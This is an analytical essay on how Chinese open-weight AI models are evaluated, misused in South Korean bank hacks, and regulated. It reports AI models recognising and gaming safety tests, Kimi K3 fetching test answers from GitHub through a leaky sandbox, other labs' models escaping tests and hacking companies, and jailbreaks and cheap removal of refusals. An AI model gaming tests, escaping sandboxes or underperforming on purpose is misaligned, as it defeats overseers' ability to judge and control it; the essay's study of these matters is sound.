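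The researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. To test whether the feature caused the behaviour or only accompanied it, they turned the feature up or down while the model answered 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Tibet and press freedom. They used 17 settings, from strong suppression to strong amplification, and had Claude Opus 4.1 grade the answers for censorship and agreement with official positions.

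This approach is better at finding a broad tendency than a secret trigger. Politics comes up often in ordinary text, so the feature is active often enough for a crosscoder to learn it. A feature that responds only to one secret phrase would almost never be active in the sample, so the same miss-rate arithmetic would apply. The method also needs a second model without the behaviour, and a person who can pick out the suspicious feature from many thousands of others. Hirundo's method of altering the weights instead needs a suspected cause to remove and a known trigger to check the result.

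Accidental triggers may be easier to find than planted ones because they tend to respond to a range of similar prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, several different coding-related prompts set off the bad behaviour in GPT-4.1, so a tester would have needed only a roughly correct guess. Someone planting a trigger, however, could choose a meaningless string of characters that no tester would type. If a search of the weights finds nothing, that is therefore better evidence against broad side effects than against deliberate sabotage.

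### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. The trigger for bad behaviour is then, in effect, any sign that the situation is real, and testers find such signs hard to fake. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that the founders of Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai a test developed by Anthropic. In the test, a fictional scenario threatens the model's goals or its continued operation. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

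Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising the test to recognising it nearly as often as American models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored close to 80 per cent. Neo Research attributes the rise to the Chinese models' greater general ability, so it is not a sign that their developers trained them to cheat.

A model may note that a scenario looks invented and still behave as it would have otherwise. It may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Clement Neo, one of the founders, worries that developers' own tests "might not reflect the actual behaviour" of a model in use. The same concern applies when outside evaluators report that a model did nothing alarming.

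This problem affects matched prompts less. A request to write a login page for a restaurant looks just as much like a test as the same request for a Uyghur group, so recognising a test should affect both sets of answers about equally. Dramatic scenarios in which someone threatens to shut the model down are much easier to recognise as tests.

### The government warnings

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese AI companies and distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024.

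The agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The American companies can check those details against their own records, but the public mostly can't. Other claims are inferences. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware, and CyberScoop quotes them as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Records of suspicious requests can show large-scale copying, but not how much of a model's ability came from it.

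Even if every allegation is true, distillation is evidence of how the companies built their models, not of hidden triggers. Distillation could, however, spread a bias from one model to another. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, based on Meta's Llama and trained on R1's answers, which often showed the same biases more strongly than R1 did.

A November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, deals with hidden behaviour more directly. It warns that Chinese models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The committees drew on company documents, briefings and existing research, and their account of the investigation mentions no model tests of their own. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) lists some of the evidence behind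 the warning, including research on insecure code after politically sensitive prompts. The committees also cite a case in which about $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. But a user who removes refusals on purpose is a separate problem from anything the developer may have left in the model.

The committees' broadest claim is that products built on a Chinese model carry "the original model's training and behavior" without disclosing where the model came from. The claim about disclosure is well supported. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's, and Bot Mutiny reports that this became public only after an independent developer worked it out. The claim about behaviour is partly an inference. The Ugandan chatbot shows that political habits can survive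 fine-tuning, but the committees' case studies of Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash mainly establish which models the companies use. Booz Allen tested only one Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, and the code it wrote for a US agency was no less secure than usual. The report's classified annex may contain stronger evidence.

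## Evidence from incidents and everyday use

An evaluator chooses the tasks in a test, so even a clear result doesn't show what people do with a model once they have it. Incident reports and adoption figures are more direct evidence of that, but they are scarce for self-hosted models because usually only the person running the copy can see the prompts.

### What a hosting company can see

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The company matched each user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. About two-thirds of the users had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and 6.5 per cent had used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. Anthropic rated 33 per cent of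 the users as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56 per cent in the second.

The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could see in detail, so better detection may explain part of the rise. Only a company that hosts a model can do this kind of study. DeepSeek or Z.ai could do one for its own online service, but nobody could do one for downloaded copies, because the developer receives no prompts, the user keeps the only logs, and there is no account to ban. If an attacker banned by Anthropic switches to a downloaded model, their later activity does not appear in the data.

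Many people who use open-weight models rent access from the developer or another company that runs the weights, instead of hosting the models themselves. The host can keep logs and close accounts.

The South Korean security firm Genians found some of the little available evidence of attackers self-hosting language models. It spent months studying a server used by Kimsuky, a North Korean state hacking group, whose logs contained traces of three programs for running language models locally. One of them, Ollama, had left key files that it creates when it first starts, so the group had probably run it and not just downloaded it. Another had left a database that it creates when a user lets a model search their documents.

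Much of the remaining evidence was tutorials saved from Korean blogs, and Genians judged that Kimsuky was still learning. The firm found no sign that the group had trained or fine-tuned a model. Ollama can run models from Meta, Mistral, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, among others, so finding it does not show whose model the group used.

### The South Korean bank breaches

The best-documented crime involving one of these developers' models is the hacking of South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that at least nine banks were targeted. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the data of at least 68,000 people leaked. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) lists about 25,000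 affected customers at Shinhan Bank, but only 119 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank.

CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). According to Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, the firm traced the attacks to one internet address. There it found a running copy of ARTEX, an open-source Chinese tool that uses a language model to look for weaknesses in a network and break in. A file on that server led to a second server in Hong Kong, where the attacker had left configuration files and records of AI sessions open to anyone.

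The files showed that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's v4.1-flash. The attacker also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in some sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can work with other companies' models. In one session the attacker asked where thieves sell stolen Korean data.

South Korean investigators also found traces of ARTEX, so CrowdStrike is not the only source for its use. CrowdStrike is the only source for which models the attacker chose, although the attacker's own configuration files are good evidence of that. CrowdStrike has only "moderate confidence" that the attacker is a Chinese speaker who wanted money. It infers the language from the Chinese prompts and the Chinese tool, but the tool is weak evidence because anyone could download it. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reported that police were still examining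 whether one person or a group was responsible.

It is also unclear whether the attacker used Anthropic's models. News reports said the attacker had used Claude, but Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) points out that some of the Claude Code sessions ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok, and that the coverage does not name the model used in the other sessions.

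The same article quotes CrowdStrike as saying that the attacker "likely accessed DeepSeek via" a company that resells access to models. If so, the DeepSeek model was hosted, and the reseller could have seen the prompts and closed the account. In their November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party call the breaches "an early warning", directly after a passage on how cheaply people can strip the safeguards from open weights. Nobody has reported that the attacker stripped any safeguards, so the breaches are a better warning about hosts that do not monitor their customers.

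ARTEX's developer responded by ending public releases and support, and by 9 October the tool's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, was gone, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). This came too late to matter much because people could keep using copies they already had, as they can when a developer withdraws open weights. From 17 October CrowdStrike observed a second attacker using ARTEX, presumably from an existing copy.

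CrowdStrike reports that a group it calls Vapor Panda, and links to China, combined ARTEX AI agents with DeepSeek and another commercial model. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the group targeted more than 200 organisations and broke deeply into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. The coverage cites no confirmation from a government or a victim. CrowdStrike could follow the campaign because the server controlling it sometimes exposed the AI agents' transcripts.

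In all three cases, the evidence about AI use came from the attackers' own servers. A more careful attacker would leave much less evidence, and an investigator with only the victim's logs may never learn whether a model was involved, or which one. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common such attacks are, and they may over-represent careless attackers.

### Hackers' discussions of GLM-5.2

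Forum posts are weaker evidence than an attacker's files, but they appear sooner. About a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Axios reported, citing Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, that people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. Screenshots shared with Axios indicated that some users had got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits, while others only had to claim a defensive purpose.

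That fits CAISI's results from a few weeks later, in which GLM-5.2 refused mainly when a request stated a malicious purpose. The forum users seem to have found this weakness before any government reported it. The posts do not show that anyone used GLM-5.2 in a successful attack. Baker thought that much of the AI-made malware so far was not very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on the scale they wanted.

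Roye Bass of the security firm Halcyon told Axios that criminals who now buy malicious chatbots could build their own from GLM-5.2. This is plausible, and it would leave even less evidence, because investigators can monitor a criminal market for such tools more easily than a private computer.

### Kimi K3's escape from a test

In a different kind of incident, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did something its user had not intended. The security firm Frontier Security was testing K3's defensive skills in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be cut off from the outside, but a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open. K3 found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the answers to the test and read off the solution. Wired first reported the incident, and The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) gives the details.

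"Escape" overstates what K3 did, since it broke through no barrier. Forkast reports that the exact technical cause is in dispute. It also quotes Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, as saying that K3 "doesn't have the same internal guardrails", but the incident does not establish that. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also got out of tests that summer and, unlike K3, then hacked real companies. GPT-5 had also looked up answers online in CAISI's 2025 hacking tests.

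Frontier replies that the American models were unreleased or had reduced safeguards for the test, whereas anyone can run K3. This is an important difference in access, but it doesn't show that K3 behaves worse. To find that out, a tester would have to put several models in the same leaky sandbox and count how many took the answers.

In this incident, a tester who had checked only K3's final answer would have credited it with defensive skill it never used. Frontier recommends blocking network access by default and reviewing the model's actions as well as its answers.

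### Defenders and ordinary businesses

Open weights help defenders too. In the clearest case, reported by Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after American models declined to help. An investigator has to show a model the attacker's code and ask what it does, which can look much like planning an attack. A self-hosted model also keeps the evidence on the victim's machines.

This may have been the breach discussed in CSIS's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face, Kimi K3's "DeepSeek Moment"*, a podcast episode from a Washington think tank about reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. If so, the company used a Chinese model to investigate an attack by American ones. This is only one case, and it doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 contributed. A defender with vetted access to an American model might not have needed it.

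Most use does not involve hacking. According to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the House committees found that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each incurred at least $5,000 in computing and running costs. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one would take up to six months.

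Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one, so neither would have appeared in sales figures. Renaming a model hides its use even from customers. The committees wrote that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". This happened when Anysphere built Cursor's Composer 2 on a Moonshot model.

Researchers therefore often use download counts instead. Bot Mutiny reports, citing the committees, that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on the leading site for open models over the preceding year. This is strong evidence of wide interest but only a rough measure of use. One download may serve millions of customers or never be used, and automated systems may download the same file repeatedly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has at least seven times as many monthly downloads as GLM-5.3, but it does not necessarily have seven times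 as many users.

Routing services such as OpenRouter can rank models by actual traffic, which is a closer measure of use than downloads. But these rankings leave out anyone who goes directly to a developer or runs a private copy, so Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges would not appear in them.

Some use of AI models doesn't show up in any commercial measure. Prokerala reports that the committees found procurement records for a Chinese military project that planned to use four Chinese companies' models on an isolated network. Such records show what the military wanted to buy but not what it did with the models.

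Heavy business use without reported harm is weak evidence that a model is safe. Airbnb's assistant handles about 29 million exchanges a year, far more than any evaluator could test, so even rare misbehaviour would probably occur there. But the public would learn of it only if someone at Airbnb noticed it, recognised the model as the cause and disclosed it, and the company has little reason to disclose it. Customer support exchanges would also reveal almost nothing about whether the model would help with weapons or hacking.

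### From an incident to a risk

A criminal's use of a model does not show how much danger the model added. In the South Korean case, the added danger depends largely on whether DeepSeek's model made the breaches possible or only quicker and cheaper. President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now lets people hack easily "even without specialized skills". Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike stressed scale instead, telling reporters that AI let one person attack many targets in a very short time.

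The public evidence better supports Meyers's view. Attacks on at least nine banks within about two weeks are a lot for one person, if it was one person. But nobody has published evidence of what the attacker could have done unaided, and the systems Coker describes, a loan enquiry service for brokers and a mobile work tool for staff, may have been easier targets than a bank's core systems. CrowdStrike's session records could help settle the matter by showing which steps the attacker directed and which the agents worked out for themselves.

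The attacker could probably have done the same with another model. ARTEX connects to ChatGPT and Claude as well as DeepSeek, and the attacker already used models from three companies, including Grok from the American company xAI. Anthropic also describes a state-sponsored group that got Claude Code to attack targets around the world with little human help, a campaign that Anthropic detected and disrupted in November 2025. A closed model may therefore have been enough to start the bank attacks, but its provider would have had a chance to stop them. That chance depends on the provider, and Grok's presence in the attacker's files suggests that providers do not always stop such use.

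Attackers may not even need the newest models. Willison (2026) quotes Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, who believes that an open-weight model from 2025, with software built around it for hacking, could break into most networks. Ptacek was giving an opinion on the OpenAI escape, not reporting a test result, but Anthropic's study gives it some support. The number of techniques that attackers used was a poor guide to their skill, with an average of about 16 for the least skilled and 20 for the most skilled. The most reliable sign of a dangerous attacker was software they had built to link the stages of an attack, and ARTEX supplies such software ready-made.

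If Ptacek is right, the capability lag matters less for poorly defended targets than for well-defended ones. A bank with a weak broker portal gains little from the months before open-weight models match Mythos, because weaker models can already attack the portal.

Earlier evaluations predicted parts of what happened. In May 2026, FAR.AI showed that DeepSeek's V4-Pro answered nearly every request for help with cyberattacks after a simple jailbreak, so it was no surprise that a DeepSeek model helped. V4-Pro did poorly on UK AISI's simulated network, which would have suggested less risk. UK AISI's cost results were a better clue, because an attempt with V4-Pro cost far less than one with Opus. Someone who wants to attack many banks quickly may care more about cost than about which model gets furthest in one attempt.

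But these were tests of V4-Pro, and the attacker used v4.1-flash inside ARTEX. To predict the breaches, an evaluator would have had to test that model, or a similar one, with the attack software criminals were about to use. This was possible in principle, because ARTEX had been public on GitHub since earlier in the year.

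## Which models get tested, how soon, and who can act

CAISI has published no assessment of v4.1-flash, the DeepSeek model used in the South Korean bank attacks. By December 2026 it had reported on eight Chinese models, each time after the public could already use the model in some form. The table shows each delay, counted from the model's launch, whether hosted or open.

| Model | Launch | CAISI's report | Days after launch | Days after weights | Main subjects |
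|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 | 253 | Ability, hacking, jailbreaks, hijacking, party narratives, cost |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 125 | 125 | As above |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About 40 | About 40 | As above |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | 36 | Ability, hacking, censorship |
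| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 at most | 30 at most | Ability, hacking, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 | 31 | Ability, hacking, safeguards, hijacking |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | 4 before the planned date | Hacking |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 | 20 | Hacking |

The figure for V4 Pro is a maximum because Digital Today, a South Korean news site, gives only the month of release.

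CAISI took about eight times as long after release to report on R1 as on GLM-5.2, mostly because nobody had told the agency to test Chinese models when DeepSeek released R1. The AI Action Plan gave that instruction on 23 July 2025, and CAISI published its first report 69 days later. That report also covered V3.1, which was then about 40 days old. CAISI's later reports have mostly taken around a month, with no clear trend.

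The Kimi K3 report was much quicker, but it was a joint effort with UK AISI and covered only a few hacking tests. CAISI finished a much broader assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days and published it nine days later. On this evidence, a narrow test takes about a week and a broad one about three weeks.

A month's delay matters when models are replaced so quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 59 days after it released GLM-5.2, so CAISI's published assessment described the company's newest flagship for only four weeks. Japan's AI Safety Institute took longer, publishing its results 108 days after the launch of GLM-5.2 and 77 days after that of GLM-5.3, going by the dates in 日本時事新聞.

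### The days between hosted launch and weight release

A developer can't recall weights after publishing them. If it launches a model as a hosted service first, the period before it releases the weights is the last time an outside finding could lead the developer to withhold them.

Many releases have no such gap, but Moonshot planned an 11-day gap for Kimi K3, and Z.ai's delay gave GLM-5.3 a 14-day gap. CAISI missed the GLM-5.3 gap, but UK AISI and CAISI published their K3 results with four days left. They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot could still have acted on that finding, although four days is very little time to retrain a model and check the result. There is no public sign that it changed its plans.

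Moonshot also had a commercial reason not to delay, because a longer test would have kept potential customers waiting. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights lets such a company use computing capacity that others have built. American export controls on advanced chips make this more attractive to Chinese developers.

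Testing the hosted service also misses part of the risk. The main new danger on the day of release is that people can alter the model, and testers can't try that without the weights. The developer could share the weights privately during the gap, but it would have to trust testers not to leak them. Testers also worry about showing a developer their confidential questions. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for analysing data without either side handing it over. Such tools might help with both problems, but the developer would still have to agree to share the weights.

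### Models and dangers without a public assessment

CAISI follows its instructions on China when choosing models to test, and among Chinese models it seems to choose the most capable. It described Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 as the most capable Chinese or open-weight models of their time. Choosing by ability is a sensible way to watch for new dangers, but it covers the most widely used models poorly. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking's first-month downloads from Hugging Face were only a tenth of R1's and less than a twentieth of those of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

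Alibaba's Qwen models are the most obvious omission. They have more than 100,000 derivatives and run Airbnb's customer service, but CAISI has not devoted a report to any of them. One appears as a comparison in the censorship test of Kimi K2 Thinking. Small, cheap models also get little attention, though the bank attacks suggest that criminals like them.

CAISI, UK AISI and the EU's AI Office do not appear to have published a comparable assessment of Mistral's models. This omission is hard to justify on safety grounds, since Mistral's models did worst in the academic comparison by Emmerson and colleagues. It exists because the American mandate concerns China, and the European body that supervises Mistral has no general duty to publish its test results.

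The reports also cover risks unevenly. Every CAISI report covers hacking, but only the first DeepSeek report and the one on GLM-5.2 measured resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking. CAISI has published no findings on how much any of these models would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, whether they scheme, or how they behave when retrained to remove refusals. It may have tested some of this privately, and there could be good reasons to keep results on weapons secret.

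The method for answering the weapons question is still under discussion. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is the difference a model makes to what a person can do.

### What developers and hosts can do with a finding

A developer that learns of a weakness after release can fix it in the next version. CAISI reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help build exploits. Four weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai has not said whether CAISI's finding influenced that training, and later tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that any improvement was small.

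Hosting companies can act sooner because they control the copies they run. They can screen requests, check who their customers are, or decline to offer a model. Their influence is greatest with very large models. Krywko notes that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, the kind of chip on which CAISI ran V4 Pro, holds 0.141 terabytes. A user would need about 20 of them just to load the model, so most people will rent it from a hosting company.

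The weak point is competition between hosts, because a customer whom one host turns away can try another. The bank attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller. A well-funded criminal group or a state can also avoid hosts entirely. 日本時事新聞 mentions reported cases in which attackers hijacked someone else's cloud account and ran an open-weight model there, which also avoided the cost of the chips.

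### Businesses and government buyers

A business can read an assessment before it adopts a model, add its own filters, or limit what the model is allowed to do. It can also use the results to protect itself against other people's use of the model. Japan's AI Safety Institute has proposed a procedure for this, called AI-MEVIS. Security teams already rank software flaws by severity, whether anyone has exploited them, and how likely exploitation is. The institute suggests that teams also consider whether a freely available model has built a working attack on the flaw.

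In the proposed procedure, the team first checks the test records to confirm which flaw the model used. It then finds out whether the company runs the affected version, whether outsiders can reach it and whether the fix is already installed. The institute acknowledges that it hasn't tested whether this helps anyone set better priorities. It also warns against postponing a repair just because a model failed to exploit the flaw. The idea seems sound because it makes a late test result useful, but the 41 flaws in ExploitBench all concern one browser component, and a company would need results on far more software.

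Governments can set conditions on what they buy. NIST describes an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI through the USAi service. This gives CAISI input before a purchase, and companies that want the contract have a reason to cooperate. The agreement provides no leverage over Moonshot or Z.ai if they aren't trying to sell to the US government.

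The government can also ban a developer's technology from its own systems. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek technology off their computer systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order came more than a year after CAISI reported how easily attackers could hijack DeepSeek's models. When the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the order, he mentioned his committee's investigation of DeepSeek but not CAISI's tests, so it is unclear how much the tests influenced the order.

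Moolenaar wants a wider ban. MeriTalk reports that his No Adversarial AI Act, which had not passed by then, would stop agencies from buying or using AI from companies with ties to foreign adversaries unless Congress and the White House budget office approved. A ban by country is easy to apply, and it covers new models without waiting for a test. But it treats a model with fairly strong safeguards the same as one with weak safeguards, so a developer gains nothing in that market by improving them.

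### The House committees' recommendations

Congress has used the test results more directly. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee cite Anthropic's and CAISI's findings on GLM-5.3 and conclude from them that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in areas such as hacking. CAISI's estimate of the lag supports this conclusion, but Epoch AI's estimate, published a month before the report, is longer and does not support it.

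The report compares Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees expect AI models to be harder to trace than the equipment.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes several of the report's 12 recommendations:

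- launch an American initiative to build open-weight models
- set a standard for where companies get their models
- create an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

The bill of materials may be the most useful of these for evaluation, because a finding about a Moonshot model helps Cursor's customers only if they know that Cursor uses one. Systematic evaluation would presumably fill some gaps in CAISI's coverage, such as Qwen, but not Mistral.

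The American initiative responds to the low price that leads companies to choose Chinese models. The committees examined whether American firms have to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will ignore security to get a lower initial cost. If he is right, more warnings will achieve little without a cheap alternative. A separate bill that advanced in September would both promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

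### EU law

The EU comes closest to requiring tests by law. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and apply to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The developer must document the model for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

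The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate and attack-test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base of R1, gives 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so C is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is a third of the threshold, and DeepSeek needed comparatively little extra training to make R1. The model that did so badly in CAISI's tests would therefore probably escape the duty to test. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities or reach, but it has to take that step itself.

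The exemption also depends on the licence. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence that restricts use by large companies does not count as open-source. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai has released weights under the MIT licence, which has no such restriction. A model released under that licence can keep the exemption unless it poses systemic risk.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Z.ai that would be 15 million euros, roughly a sixth of its 2025 revenue.

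Mistral is based in Paris and can't easily ignore an order from the AI Office. A Chinese company with few assets in Europe could, although it might lose European customers. In either case, a recall would remove the official download, but copies already downloaded would stay in use. Under the Act, a developer needs no approval before it publishes weights, and the public may never see its evaluations.

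The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act, part of a package called the digital omnibus, mainly postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment. They did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

### The American framework

The US framework is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and expressly imposed no licensing requirement. Thirty days would be enough for an assessment like CAISI's 22-day study of GLM-5.2. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in an October 2026 analysis.

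That pressure works on American companies but not on a Chinese developer that publishes weights from abroad, because export controls govern what leaves the United States. Z.ai is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, and it released GLM-5.3 anyway. The US government can therefore delay a hosted American model, which its developer could later withdraw, but not a Chinese open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw once it is released. Axios reported in August that the administration seemed to be looking for ways to regulate open models.

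### Requiring tests before weights come out

The case for a legal requirement is that a dangerous release can't be undone, while a short delay would do most users little harm. CAISI needed about three weeks for GLM-5.2, and open-weight models already trail closed ones by months. The law could also make developers publish the results and state in advance what would stop a release, which Z.ai's voluntary fortnight did not do.

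Testing is a financial burden for small developers, but they can afford some kinds of test. Japan's institute ran GLM-5.3 through ExploitBench for about 679 dollars. Biology tests on a retrained copy cost far more. A law could require a few cheap tests from every developer and the expensive ones only for models that do well on the cheap ones. This would identify dangerous models better than the EU's compute threshold does, though a developer might be tempted to make its model underperform on the cheap tests.

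Enforcement abroad is much harder. A Western law would cover Mistral, OpenAI's open-weight releases and newer companies such as Thinking Machines Lab, which released its first model in July 2026, but a Chinese developer could ignore it and publish on a Chinese site. If the law slowed only Western developers, it would push users towards the less-tested models. Governments could reduce this effect by requiring large hosts and business users within their reach to show that a model has been tested before they deploy it, though this would not affect criminals who host models themselves.

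China could impose a binding requirement on its own developers, and it already makes them assess public services before launch. It might prefer to restrict overseas access to its best models, and the House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered this. That would limit misuse abroad but also stop CAISI from downloading the models to test them.

A short delay would do little harm to open research, but a ban would do a great deal, because much of the best evidence on hidden behaviour came from researchers who could read or change the weights. Chan told Krywko that it would be "a mistake to give up on open weight". A testing requirement need not lead to a ban, but it would give some official the power to block a release, and governments have commercial and political interests in such decisions. After the Commerce Secretary's remarks on CAISI's first DeepSeek report,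 a Chinese developer would have good reason to object if the Commerce Department could block its releases.

On balance, a short compulsory test seems justified for open-weight models near the frontier, if the criteria are public and independent testers get the weights. It would be most useful for models from Europe and the United States. Unless Beijing adopts a similar rule, the realistic options for Chinese models are to test them faster after release and to make hosts and buyers act on the results.
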